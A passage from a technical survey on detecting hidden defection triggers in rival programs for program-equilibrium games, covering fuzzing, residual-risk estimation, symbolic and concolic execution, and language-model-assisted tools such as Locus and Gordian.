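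The best of the five models, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote a correct program for both rules in 65.8% of cases, and the two weakest did so in 11.1%. When the researchers stated the rules in words, Qwen3.8-27B got both right every time. It could write either program, so its failures came from how it used the examples. (These were fairly small models, and the researchers had turned off the reasoning mode of those that had one.)

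A model that has classified a rival as playing tit for tat may overlook a few moves that don't fit. Ordinary code should compare the predicted moves with the real ones and report any mismatch in words, such as "the rival defected in round four, although the player had cooperated in round three".

### When a run gives the wrong impression

The grudge program above cooperates in every round against a player who always cooperates. A model given only the message "all ten tests passed" may conclude that the rival cooperates unconditionally. A better message would be "the rival cooperated on ten histories, and 1,013 remain untested". Le and colleagues similarly warn that a "secure" verdict from FALCON means only that no valid probe exposed a violation.

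Sometimes the fault is in the harness, the code that sets up the test and collects the result. Yen and colleagues found faulty tests in 15 of their 100 coding tasks. The tests called a function whose name wasn't in the instructions, so a model could pass only by guessing the name or learning it from the feedback. The researchers left these tasks out of their main coding comparisons. In FALCON, the faithfulness checks rejected 11.39% of 24,515 probes written for the software-project tasks, mostly because the trace didn't show that the target function had produced the reported behaviour.

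In a program game, a harness could easily pass the rival its own past moves instead of the player's. Tit for tat would then cooperate in the first round and copy its own cooperation in every later round. The player would conclude that it always cooperates and might defect throughout the real match, earning 14 points over ten rounds instead of the 30 from steady cooperation. A player can catch this kind of mistake by first running the harness on programs whose behaviour is known, including tit for tat. The harness should also record its own errors separately from the rival's, as FALCON's probes do.

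A shortened trace can also leave out the part that matters. Yen and colleagues cut each item in the test details at 300 characters. A rival that computes a checksum over 2,000 characters of source code, one at a time, would fill a trace of a few hundred entries long before it chose a move, so the trace would show the start of the checksum but no sign of a defection. The trace should always include the last branches before the program returns and the number of missing entries.

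### The missing experiment

No study of program games seems to have measured how much models gain from running a rival's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner let models read an opponent's previous program but describe no tool for running it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code instead of running it. In *CodeClash* (2025), models edit competing programs between rounds, but the only new information they get is match results and logs.

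An experiment could fill this gap with the strategies in SPARC, on which the best reader scored 88.0%. It would compare four conditions:

| Condition | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| Reading only | The source code and a certificate template |
| One run | The same, plus the trace of a match against a player who always cooperates |
| Chosen runs | The same as reading only, plus a tool that runs the program on histories the model picks |
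| Runs and symbolic analysis | The same as chosen runs, plus a tool that solves for inputs leading to a given line |

SPARC's original question wouldn't work here, because the single run would reveal the answer for a deterministic strategy. The researchers could instead ask the model to predict the rival's move after each of 20 histories that the tools are blocked from running. They could also ask whether the rival ever defects within ten rounds after the player has cooperated three times in a row. They would get the correct answers by running all 1,023 histories.

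The researchers could add rivals with hidden behaviour by planting a trigger in copies of the cooperative strategies, such as a particular pattern of moves that makes the copy defect. A model then couldn't do well by assuming that familiar code behaves as usual. The random strategies need a separate test in which the model estimates the probability of a defection.

Every condition should have the same total budget for model use, computer time and the solver. Otherwise, a model with tools might do better simply because it had more time to reason. In the reading-only condition, the model could use the whole budget for longer reasoning or for several independent answers followed by a majority vote. The researchers should repeat the test at several budgets, since the best method may depend on the budget.

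Two further comparisons would show where any improvement comes from. In the first, the model would choose histories to examine but not receive the results, much as Liang and colleagues gave models example inputs without outputs. If it did as well as a model given the results, the benefit would come from reasoning about specific cases. In the second, the model would receive results from the same number of runs on random histories, which would show whether its own choices were better than random ones.

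SPARC has 154 deterministic programs, so with accuracy near 85%, chance alone could move a score by almost 6 percentage points in either direction. The researchers should therefore compare the conditions program by program, not just on average. They should also allow "don't know" as an answer and count missed triggers and false alarms separately, because a player loses a different number of points for each.

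## Choosing test inputs and estimating what they miss

If the rival is deterministic and the match lasts ten rounds, a player can test every history, so there are no misses to estimate. The rival can react only to the player's first nine moves, because the tenth comes too late, so there are 2<sup>9</sup>, or 512, sequences to play. Each match also tests the shorter histories within its sequence. For example, the first four moves are the rival's input in round five. The 512 matches therefore cover all 1,023 histories, and a fast program can play them in about a second.

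A 200-round match has 2<sup>199</sup> sequences, or roughly 8 × 10<sup>59</sup>. A computer playing a billion matches a second would need about 10<sup>43</sup> years to try them all, so the player has to pick a sample.

Sometimes testing a small part of that space is enough. If the code uses only the player's last three moves, there are 15 cases to check: eight combinations of three moves and the seven shorter histories at the start. The player can find out whether a deterministic rival ever defects first by playing one match and cooperating in all 200 rounds. A player who expects to defect only occasionally can try all 19,901 sequences with at most two defections, which takes 20 seconds at a thousand matches a second. Allowing a third defection raises the total to about 1.3 million and the time to 22 minutes.

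### Random and property-based fuzzing

Random fuzzing is a loop. A generator produces a history, the sandbox runs the rival on it, and a check tests whether the result is bad. The loop saves the history if the result is bad, then starts again.

A generator that picks moves by coin flip is easy to program, but only about one in a million of its histories begins with 20 cooperations in a row, whereas a cooperative player begins that way every time. It is better to mix several generators. One can flip coins, another can defect in 2% of rounds, and a third can replay the moves of known strategies such as tit for tat.

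Property-based fuzzing uses the same loop but starts from a written rule. As *Agentic Property-Based Testing* explains, the user describes the permitted inputs and a property that should always hold, and the software searches for a counterexample. This property requires the rival to cooperate whenever the player has just cooperated twice:

```python
def check(rival, moves):
    for i in range(2, len(moves) + 1):
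        history = moves[:i]
        if history[-2:] == ["C", "C"]:
            assert rival(MY_SOURCE, history) == "C"
```

Tit for tat passes, but the grudge program from the previous section fails, perhaps on a random history 150 moves long. Tools such as Hypothesis, a Python library, then delete and simplify moves as long as the program still fails. Here they could shorten the history to D, D, D, C, C, which makes the cause much easier to see.

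The language-model agent in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* infers properties from a program's code and documentation, then writes and runs tests for them. This works when the software's authors want it to be correct, but a rival's comments may be misleading, so a player should decide which properties to test before reading them.

When the input is a source file, random characters are a poor choice because a rival that tries to run them will only get an error. The player can instead change their own program in ways that don't affect its behaviour, such as adding spaces or renaming variables. Adding between 0 and 999 spaces at the end produces every remainder when the rival divides the file's length by 1,000, so a thousand runs are certain to expose the 137 trigger in the first section's example. A player who hasn't submitted yet can then choose a version that the rival treats well.

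Any change in the rival's move across these versions is suspicious in itself. *ROSA* (2025), a tool for finding backdoors, relies on the same idea. A file server should react to all wrong passwords in much the same way, so a wrong password that gets a different reaction may have triggered a backdoor. ROSA found all 17 backdoors in its benchmark, in an hour and a half on average. The researchers had planted ten of them.

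### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Random fuzzing learns nothing from one test to the next. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps the inputs that reached new code and builds on them. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes how American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the best-known tool of this kind, does it:

1. Before testing, AFL adds instructions to the program that record each jump from one block of code to another.
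2. It picks a saved input, makes a small random change and runs the program.
3. If the run made a jump that no earlier run had made, AFL saves the new input for further changes.
4. Otherwise, it discards the input.

The choice of test inputs can greatly affect what testing finds. Suppose a rival defects if the player's first 32 moves match a secret sequence. There are 2<sup>32</sup> (about 4.3 billion) possible openings, so a million coin-flip histories have only about a 0.02% chance of including the right one.

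Now suppose the rival compares the moves one at a time in a loop and stops at the first mismatch. Some fuzzers also record how often each branch runs, so they can tell when a history gets further through the loop. A random opening has about 16 wrong moves. Flipping one of the 199 moves at random fixes the next mistake about once in 199 tries, so the search takes roughly 3,200 tries, plus any spent on older histories. Marcel Böhme (2023), a computer scientist who studies fuzzing, gave a similar example in a talk. Random inputs need about four billion tries to produce the text "bad!", but a fuzzer starting from a near miss needs about a thousand.

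A rival's author can remove this help by comparing all 32 moves at once, with `history[:32] == SECRET`. A history with 31 correct moves then takes the same branch as one with none. Directed fuzzers, which try to reach a chosen line of code, can also fail to tell these histories apart. *BullsEye* (2026) explains that AFLGo, the first practical directed fuzzer, scores inputs by how many steps through the code separate their runs from the target. Two inputs that reach the same branch get the same score, even if one is closer to satisfying the branch's condition.

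### Full coverage with a hidden defection

A coverage report is useful when it shows a gap. If no test has run a particular `return "D"`, the player knows where to look next. But a report of 100% doesn't show that the rival has no triggers, as this program demonstrates:

```python
def rival(opp_source, history):
    return "CD"[history[:32] == SECRET]
```

Python treats a false comparison as 0 and a true one as 1, so the program returns the first letter, C, unless the opening matches. The same line of code produces both moves, with no `if` and only one path, so a single test gives full line, branch and path coverage. But coverage measures which code ran, and just one of 4.3 billion openings reveals the defection.

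### What a clean record proves

Suppose *n* independent random tests produce no defection. If the rival defects on a share *p* of the inputs that the generator produces, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

If a program passes n random tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which is 0.3% after 1,000 tests and 3 in a million after a million. If the true rate were any higher, the program would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. A player who wants a 95% chance of hitting one particular 32-bit value needs about 13 billion random tests.

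The tests have to be independent, so the player should count matches rather than moves, because the 200 moves in one match depend on one another. The bound also applies only to the mix of inputs that the generator produces. Suppose a rival defects once the player has cooperated for the first 100 rounds. Coin flips produce that opening with probability 2<sup>−100</sup>, so a million tests will find no defection. The rival's defection rate on coin-flip histories really is below 3 in a million, but it defects in every match against a player who always cooperates.

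Security testers face a milder version of this problem. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) says that an estimate of the remaining risk applies to an attacker whose fuzzer and resources are no better than the tester's. A rival program's author doesn't need a fuzzer, because they choose the trigger themselves and can suit it to the opponents the program is likely to meet.

### Estimating behaviour that no test has shown

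A player can use the 3/*n* bound only after defining a bad result. They may also want to know whether the rival has any behaviour, bad or not, that the tests haven't revealed.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked on a similar problem while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. They wanted to estimate the probability that the next message would use a key they had never seen. Their estimate was the number of keys seen exactly once, divided by the number of messages. If many keys have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared yet.

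The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* tests the method on simulated messages. After 2,000 messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would have a new key was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. In 1,000 further messages, 41.2% of the keys were new.

In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied this to software by treating kinds of program behaviour like species a biologist catalogues. For a rival, a species could be a trace, the set of lines that ran. If 5,000 random histories produce 40 different traces and ten appear only once, the chance that the next history produces a new trace is about 10/5,000, or 0.2%.

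This also puts an upper limit on the residual risk, the probability that the next test reveals a problem nobody has found. Each species can be split in two, one for inputs that cause a bad result and one for inputs that don't. If every test so far has been clean, any bad result would then belong to a new species, so it can't be more likely than discovering a new species.

When a bad result is clearly defined, 3/*n* is often the tighter limit (0.06% in this example). The Good-Turing figure is more useful for deciding whether the search is still finding new behaviour, but it can fall to zero without proving anything. For example, every run of the one-line program above produces the same trace, so after two tests no trace has appeared exactly once and the estimate is 0.

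A related formula estimates the total number of species by adding *f*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup>/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>) to the number seen so far, where *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of species seen once and *f*<sub>2</sub> the number seen twice. In one of the Fuzzing Book's tests on a program that reads web pages, 200,000 inputs produced 66 different traces, and the formula predicted a total of about 73. After 400,000 inputs, the count was 72.

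The estimate depends on what the player counts. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a hypothetical program in which the hundredth test is the first to enter a large, rarely used section. The number of code blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so the Good-Turing estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reach at least one such block. Only 3 of the 100 do, so their estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of Good-Turing's.

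Coverage-guided fuzzing causes the opposite error. The fuzzer gets better at reaching rare code as it saves useful inputs, so its chance of finding a particular bug rises over time. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for purely random tests substantially understate the risk in this case. An engineer who trusts them may stop the campaign orders of magnitude too early to reach the intended level of safety. A player can avoid the problem by using coverage-guided fuzzing to find triggers, then running a separate batch of purely random tests to estimate the risk.

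### Why each discovery costs more than the last

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much extra computing power helps, using data from almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time. With twice the machines, a fuzzer finds the same bugs in half the time. But finding one more bug in the same time might require doubling the machines, and finding the next might require doubling them again. Böhme and Falk rescaled the times from real runs instead of running more machines, and assumed that machines share their discoveries instantly, which makes the results look better than they would be in practice.

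Suppose a rival has five triggers, which fire on one random history in 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 respectively. A hundred tests will probably find the first two. Finding the third takes about a thousand tests, and the fourth about ten thousand. Each new trigger takes ten times as many tests as the last, although finding the earlier ones again still takes few.

Extra tests still lower the 3/*n* bound, but they soon become an inefficient way to find new behaviour. If running ten times as many tests has revealed nothing new, the player will usually do better to change the generator, reread the code or use symbolic execution to solve for the trigger.

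### How many times to run a random program

To estimate the probability *p* that a rival with random choices defects after a given history, to within a margin *m* and with 95% confidence, a player needs about

*n* = 1.96<sup>2</sup> × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*<sup>2</sup>

runs. The number is largest when *p* is one half:

| Margin of error | Runs needed for one history |
|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 97 |
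| ±5 percentage points | 385 |
| ±1 percentage point | 9,604 |
| ±0.1 percentage points | 960,400 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. Estimating the defection rate to within 5 percentage points after each of the 1,023 histories of a ten-round match takes about 394,000 runs, or under seven minutes at a thousand runs a second. If every rate is close to one half, each estimate has a 5% chance of missing by more than its margin, so about 50 of the 1,023 will.

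A player who only wants to see a rare defection once needs fewer runs. If the rival defects 1% of the time, 299 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. After a surprising defection, the player should repeat the same history with new random seeds. A defection triggered by the history alone will recur every time, while a random one will recur only some of the time.

The sandbox can also treat the random numbers as inputs. If it replaces `random.random` with a function that returns numbers chosen by the player, such as 0.001 and 0.999, it can make the program take both branches of most random choices without relying on chance. This shows which moves are possible but not how likely they are, so the player still has to get the probabilities from the code or from ordinary runs.

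### Using a model to aim the search

Reading the code can tell a fuzzer where to look. This rival plays tit for tat unless the player has often defected once and then cooperated twice:

```python
def rival(opp_source, history):
    stage = 0
    for i in range(len(history) - 2):
        if history[i:i+3] == ["D", "C", "C"]:
            stage = stage + 1
    if stage > 40:
        return "D"
    return history[-1] if history else "C"
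```

If moves are chosen by coin flip, fewer than one match in ten million reaches the trigger within 200 rounds. A model that reads the code can point to the branch `stage > 40` and suggest repeating D, C, C 41 times, and a single run then confirms the defection. If the model finds the branch but can't work out a complete input, it can instead give the fuzzer the intermediate goal of raising `stage`. The fuzzer would then save any history that raises `stage` and keep modifying that history. Without that goal, a fuzzer that records only which branches ran can't distinguish a `stage` of 5 from a `stage` of 40.

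Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Human in the Loop for Fuzz Testing*, list bugs that lie behind several intermediate states among the typical weaknesses of automatic fuzzers. They also warn that language models produce invalid inputs and invent details. Several recent systems therefore have the model propose something and then test it:

- *PBFuzz* (2025) has an agent form a theory about what triggers a bug and check it with property-based tests. It triggered 57 vulnerabilities in Magma, a benchmark of real bugs in widely used software, more than any system it was compared with.
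- Gentoo, the system in *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026), has an agent write an input generator and then tells it which important conditions in the program the generator fails to satisfy.
- AFuzz, from *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), starts from a known bug and looks for similar ones. It found 40 bugs in V8, Google's JavaScript engine, including three duplicates. A player could do the same with a trigger from one opponent's earlier program.

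### Intermediate goals: Locus

*Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested intermediate goals on Magma. One bug, in a library that reads PNG images, occurs only if the file contains a colour palette. The model added a check partway through the program that stops the run if no palette has appeared by then. With this three-line change, AFLGo triggered the bug eight times faster.

A wrong check would throw away inputs the fuzzer needs, so Locus uses symbolic execution to search for a run that fails the check but still reaches the bug. If it finds one, the model has to try again.

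Zhu and colleagues added Locus to eight fuzzers and ran each combination ten times per bug, for up to 24 hours. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzing*, took the other approach and had the model write the starting inputs. Their system, Randluzz, follows the chain of function calls towards the bug. Whenever an input leaves the chain, Randluzz queries the model for a change to that input that would reach the next function. They tested it on 14 known bugs and ran each test four times.

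| Fuzzer | Average speed-up with intermediate goals (Zhu and colleagues) | Average speed-up with model-written inputs (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| AFLGo | 17.0 times | 4.8 times |
| Beacon | 22.1 times | 3.4 times |
| SelectFuzz | 214.2 times | Slower |
| Titan | 28.0 times | Not tested |
| WindRanger | Not tested | 2.1 times |
| AFL | 20.4 times | Not tested |
| AFL++ | 15.3 times | Not tested |
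| MOPT | 5.5 times | Not tested |
| Fox | 10.6 times | Not tested |

The two studies used different bugs, so the columns aren't directly comparable. The second study compares the model's inputs with a set that earlier researchers collected.

The averages for Locus also overstate its usual benefit. A few bugs became hundreds of times faster to find, including one that SelectFuzz triggered in 5 seconds instead of more than two hours. But half of the individual speed-ups were at most 2.9 times for SelectFuzz and 2.1 times for AFL++. Preparing the checks took 8 to 23 minutes per program, and model use cost an average of $0.72 per bug.

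Four of the bugs were not triggered by any of the four directed fuzzers within 24 hours, with or without Locus. In a few cases the extra checks slowed the search, and AFL missed one bug that it had previously found just before the deadline.

The checks need to be validated, because unvalidated ones can make fuzzing slower than using no checks at all. For one image-library bug, AFL++ needed 2,555 seconds by itself, 682 with validated checks and 33,931 with unvalidated ones. For another bug, unvalidated checks caused a search that otherwise took 15 hours to time out. Symbolic execution can't always validate a check, especially when loops lie between the check and the bug. A player who uses a model's intermediate goals should therefore use them to help choose which histories the fuzzer tries first, but not to rule any out.

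### Model-written inputs: Randluzz

The results for model-written inputs varied even more. AFLGo found one bug in 34 seconds instead of more than 16 hours. SelectFuzz took 17,273 seconds instead of 253 to find another bug, which is the main reason for its worse average.

Feng and colleagues examined two failures. In the first, the faulty function read four bytes and combined them into a number. Their tool couldn't find which functions called it, and the operation was too common for the model to identify which part of the program the function belonged to. After an hour, the model hadn't written an input that reached the function. All four fuzzers had found this bug with the older inputs, but none found it with the model's.

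In the second failure, the model's input reached the faulty code but contained far more data than necessary. Most random changes then landed in parts of the file unrelated to the bug, and WindRanger's search time rose from 193 to 20,978 seconds. A model that suggests a history for a rival's program can likewise make it too long, so the player should ask for the shortest history that reaches the suspicious branch and let the fuzzer vary it.

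## Solving for the inputs that make a program defect

A fuzzer has to come across a triggering input by trying many candidates, while symbolic execution works one out from the conditions in the code. This rival plays tit for tat unless the player's source code has an unlucky length:

```python
def rival(opp_source, history):
    if len(opp_source) % 9973 == 4021:
        return "D"
    if len(history) == 0:
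        return "C"
    return history[-1]
```

The analysis replaces the inputs with unknowns: *n* for the length of the source code, *h* for the number of past moves and *m* for the player's last move. The program has three paths:

| Path condition | Move returned |
|---|---|
| *n* mod 9973 = 4021 | D |
| *n* mod 9973 ≠ 4021 and *h* = 0 | C |
| *n* mod 9973 ≠ 4021 and *h* > 0 | *m* |

Given the condition in the top row, an SMT solver immediately returns a triggering length, such as *n* = 4021. If the player adds the condition *n* > 4021, the solver returns another, such as 13,994. Ten thousand random lengths would have only about a 63% chance of including a triggering one (1 − (9972/9973)<sup>10,000</sup>).

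A player could also find this trigger by trying 9,973 lengths in a row. The solver's advantage is much larger for rarer triggers, like the secret 32-move opening that random histories hit once in 4.3 billion tries. The rival's code contains the secret sequence, so the solver can copy it from the condition. The solver also works on the one-line version of that rival, which has only one path, because the player can ask whether the returned letter can ever be "D" instead of asking which lines run.

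### Proving that a rival has no trigger

The same three paths can show when this rival is safe. Suppose the tournament limits programs to 4,000 characters. To find out whether the rival ever defects first, the player assumes *n* ≤ 4000 and no past defections, then checks each path again. The top path requires a number no larger than 4,000 that leaves remainder 4,021, which is impossible. The middle path returns C, and the bottom path copies the last move, which must be C. The rival therefore never defects first against any program the tournament allows. If the limit were 10,000 characters, exactly one length would make it defect first.

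Li, Meng and Duck (2025) state in *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* that a property holds for a program exactly when it holds on every path. To prove a property this way, the engine must list every path that fits the assumptions, and the solver must return "unsatisfiable" for each one that would break the property. A timeout or an "unknown" leaves that path unresolved. The formulas must also match Python's actual behavior.

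When all of this holds, the result is much stronger than that of fuzzing that finds no defect, which only puts a limit on the failure rate. An exhausted search rules out a defect for every input within its bounds, even inputs that the rival's author chose with care. But a search that stops after an hour without finding a trigger proves nothing about the paths it didn't reach.

### Mixing real runs with solving

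Concolic execution combines concrete runs, meaning runs on actual values, with symbolic ones. Luo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Agentic Concolic Execution*, describe the usual loop:

1. Run the program on an input and record the condition at each branch.
2. Keep the conditions up to one of the branches and reverse the last.
3. Ask the solver for an input that satisfies the new list.
4. Run the program on that input and repeat.

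Suppose the player starts the rival above with a 2,000-character program and an empty history. The run records two conditions, *n* mod 9973 ≠ 4021 and *h* = 0. Reversing the first condition gives a 4,021-character program, which makes the rival defect. Keeping the first and reversing the second gives a history with at least one move. These three runs cover all three paths.

The real runs also supply values that the solver can't work out. Imagine a rival that contains this condition:

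```python
if len(history) == checksum(opp_source) % 10:
    return "D"
```

The solver may not be able to reason about `checksum`, but a run shows that the player's own program gives a remainder of, say, 7. The engine puts 7 into the condition, and the solver returns a history of seven moves.

A player who has settled on a program can take this further by fixing the source code from the start and leaving only the history unknown. Every condition that depends only on the source code, however complicated, then becomes either true or false, but the result covers only that one program.

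### Where solvers get stuck

The number of paths can double at every `if` that depends on an unknown. Feng, Gupta and colleagues ran KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution engine for C and C++, on 100 programs averaging fewer than 16 lines (*Can Large Language Models Simulate Symbolic Execution Output Like KLEE?*, 2025). KLEE found about 25 paths per program on average, but 1,002 in one 15-line program.

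Strategies that react to each past move produce especially many paths. The grudge program from an earlier section adds 3 for every defection and subtracts 1 for every cooperation, so the engine branches at every move. For histories of up to nine moves, the program has 1,023 paths, one for each history. Symbolic execution then has to cover as many cases as trying every history would, and it takes longer.

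The player can avoid this by rewriting the loop so that one formula gives the new value of `grudge` from the old value and the next move. A 200-round match then becomes a single problem with 199 unknown moves. The solver can work out that two defections in a row provoke this rival but one never does, because it raises `grudge` only to 3.

Loops without a fixed limit are worse, because an engine treats each possible number of passes as a separate path, so the search may never end. Li and colleagues point out that KLEE and similar tools avoid this by stopping after a set number of passes, which leaves longer runs unexplored. A loop over the history is at least limited by the length of the match.

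Sometimes the size of the input gives a safe limit on the number of loop passes. *Symbolon* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an image reader that takes this number from a 16-bit field in the file, so the loop could run 65,535 times. The test files were 300 bytes long and had room for only 23 entries, so 23 passes were enough. The system uses a language model to make rewrites like this before KLEE runs. Across 32 programs, it raised the number of lines covered to an average of 3.69 times the original figure.

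When a rival runs the player's program and the player's source code is treated as an unknown, the engine would have to analyse every program the player could submit. If the source code is fixed, the engine can follow the call into the player's program, but it has to combine that program's paths with the rival's. If the player's program also runs the rival, the calls between them may nest to no fixed depth.

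Floating-point numbers, which computers use for decimals, can make a proof wrong. Consider this condition, where `d` is the number of times the player has defected:

```python
if 0.1 * d != d / 10:
    return "D"
```

In exact arithmetic the two sides are always equal, so a solver that uses exact arithmetic will report that the rival can't defect here. But Python rounds, so for three defections it computes 0.30000000000000004 on the left and 0.3 on the right, and the rival defects.

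Solvers can model the rounding bit by bit, but the formulas become very large. Luo and colleagues describe a program that counts the 32-bit numbers between two inputs. For 1.00 and 1.00001, its loop runs 84 times, and each pass adds conditions that the solver has to break down into individual bits. Researchers spent more than ten months building a version of KLEE that could solve this example, and it still failed on numbers with higher precision.

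Python adds a further difficulty because its symbolic engines usually pass the program stand-in objects that carry an unknown along with an ordinary value. Chen, Hong and Yu (2026), in *ConcoLixir*, explain that many library functions accept such an object but return a plain Python value. The unknown is then lost, and later branches look as if they could go only one way. An engine can therefore run out of paths to explore without having considered them all, so the player shouldn't treat that as a proof.

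### Triggers behind a cryptographic hash

A rival's author can also defeat the solver on purpose:

```python
if sha256(opp_source.encode()).hexdigest() == TARGET:
    return "D"
```

SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function. It turns any text into a 256-bit fingerprint, and finding a text that matches a given fingerprint is extremely hard by design. The path condition takes one line to write, but no solver can be expected to find a source file that satisfies it. A reader can see the branch but can't tell which program, if any, it targets. `TARGET` might be the fingerprint of one opponent's published program, or a random number that no program anyone writes will ever match.

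In a one-shot game, running the rival on the live input still shows which branch it takes. This also works for the other failures, because a concrete run doesn't have to list paths, model rounding or track unknowns.

Hashing the history protects a trigger only in a long match. In a ten-round match, the player can run all 1,023 histories, so the hash makes no difference. In a 200-round match, neither the solver nor the fuzzer can find a trigger that needs one exact fingerprint. But if the rival defects whenever the fingerprint is divisible by 1,000, the fuzzer will find the trigger after trying about a thousand random histories, even though the solver can't.

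### Replacing the solver with a language model

Language models can read loops, library calls and Python objects without translating them into formulas. Several systems therefore still divide the program into paths but use a model to reason about them.

Li and colleagues built AutoBug (called AutoExe in an early version of their paper). It divides a program's paths into a finite number of groups, so the search is finite even if the program contains an endless loop. For each group, it cuts the program down to the lines relevant to the property being checked, then asks a language model whether the property always holds on those paths.

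One example is a Python function that rounds a number to the nearest integer, with halves rounded away from zero. The property to check is that the result is never further from zero than the input, which is false because 2.5 becomes 3. GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted the property when given the whole 430-token function, but rejected it when given only the 69 tokens that handle positive inputs ending in ".5".

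The improvement was smaller across whole test sets. Average accuracy across seven models with 4 to 70 billion parameters rose from 86.4% to 91.1% on 85 Python problems, and from 65.9% to 72.4% on 31 problems with handwritten properties. Because more than a quarter of the answers on the second set were still wrong, a model's answer that no path defects is not a proof. Li and colleagues also list complicated integer and Boolean reasoning as one weakness of this approach, so a solver is a better choice for a remainder like the one at the start of this section.

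Luo and colleagues built ConcoLLMic, which uses language models throughout the concolic loop. A model first adds logging statements to the program. After each run, one agent describes the conditions for a new path in ordinary language, code or formulas, and another looks for an input that meets them, using tools that include an SMT solver. For the floating-point program above, the description is simply to find two numbers with fewer than 20 representable numbers between them. Luo and colleagues measured 115% to 233% more coverage than with conventional symbolic execution tools, and found 11 new bugs. The ConcoLLMic project page gives an average cost of about $0.21 per test case. At that price, 1,023 tests would cost about $215, while running a fast rival on every ten-round history costs almost nothing.

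Feng, Gupta and colleagues tried replacing the engine with GPT-4o. They trained it on KLEE's output for 80 programs and asked it to produce the output for 20 others. It got the number of paths right for four programs and identified the path with the most conditions for four. For the program with 1,002 paths, it predicted 12. GPT-4o is an old model and the test was small, but there is little reason to have a model guess a list that KLEE can compute exactly for programs of this size.

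### Helping the solver: Gordian

A model can instead deal only with the calculation that blocks the solver. Gordian, from Bouras and Mechtaev (2026), in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, does this on top of KLEE. Here is one of their small C examples, rewritten as a rival's program:

```python
def rival(opp_source, history):
    n = len(opp_source)
    b = (n * n + 6) % 97
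    if b == 42 and n > 20:
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Gordian would look for the defection as follows:

1. It runs KLEE with the solver's time limits cut by 90% and lists the branches that KLEE didn't reach. Branches that come early in the program and guard a lot of code go to the top of the list.
2. A language model reads the code around one of these branches, picks out the difficult calculation (here the formula for `b`) and writes extra code to help with it, known as ghost code. In this case the ghost code works backwards from a value of `b` to values of `n`.
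3. Gordian replaces the calculation with a new unknown, and KLEE collects the remaining conditions, *b* = 42 and *n* > 20.
4. The ghost code tries every number from 0 to 96 and finds that 6 and 91 both give 42.
5. The condition *n* > 20 rules out 6 and leaves 91.
6. Gordian runs the original program on the result, a source file of 91 characters, and confirms that it defects.

If no candidate fits the other conditions, Gordian takes the nearest input that does, runs the original calculation forwards and tries again. In an example from a mathematics library, the program takes a branch only if an angle is at least 2 radians and its sine and cosine have opposite signs. The solver first proposes a sine of 10 and a cosine of −1, which no angle has. The ghost code returns the closest match, about 1.67 radians. Gordian raises this to 2 to meet the minimum. The sine is then about 0.909 and the cosine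 about −0.416, so the program takes the branch.

Working backwards is one of three kinds of ghost code. The second kind is for calculations that discard too much information to reverse, where the model can write a simpler substitute that the solver can handle. The third kind is for programs that link many objects together, where the model can list a few meaningful arrangements, such as a chain or a ring, so that KLEE doesn't have to search every possible set of links.

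Bouras and Mechtaev tested Gordian on 53 "logic bombs", small C programs that each hide one branch behind something that is hard for symbolic execution. These programs are about 21 lines each, similar in size to many rival programs. They also measured line coverage on a mathematics library and on four programs that read structured text. Each tool had 36 hours per run.

| Test | Best KLEE version | Best ConcoLLMic run | Best Gordian run |
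|---|---|---|---|
| Logic bombs triggered, out of 53 | 21 | 35 | 50 |
| Lines covered in the mathematics library | 70.2% | 31.1% | 90.2% |
| Lines covered in the four text-reading programs | 26.1% | 8.4% | 56.1% |

Gordian's two coverage gains over KLEE, 28.5% and 115.2%, are relative. The larger gain looks less impressive in absolute terms, since Gordian still failed to cover 44% of the lines in those programs. Gordian used 96% fewer tokens than ConcoLLMic and 91% fewer than Cottontail, another model-based system, because it calls the model only for the difficult fragments.

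ConcoLLMic's coverage was low here, whereas Luo and colleagues reported large gains. The two teams tested different programs, and in this comparison Gordian's developers ran ConcoLLMic. They attribute most of its trouble with the text-reading programs to failures when the model inserted logging statements, and its trouble with the mathematics library to long chains of floating-point conditions. Short rival programs are more like the logic bombs, on which ConcoLLMic did much better than KLEE.

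### What a check on the original program guarantees

The model's ghost code may be wrong, so Gordian runs every input it generates on the original program before counting it. If a player does the same under the game's conditions, every trigger in the final list is real, because the unmodified rival has defected on that input. Mistakes in the ghost code can still waste time.

The rule does not protect against missed triggers. All 53 logic bombs have a hidden branch that some input reaches, but Gordian's best run missed three of these branches. A player who took the lack of a finding as proof of safety would have been wrong about those three programs.

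In the small example above, the ghost code returns only 6 and 91, but 103 also gives 42. If the rival defected only for lengths above 100, neither candidate would work, and Gordian could give up even though a trigger exists. Bouras and Mechtaev say that "unsatisfiable" here means only that Gordian found no answer with its current approximation and budget. Of the 100 attempts to reverse a calculation that they examined, 45 reached the intended branch. The ghost code was faulty in 37, and in the other 18 it looked plausible but the search didn't settle on an answer.

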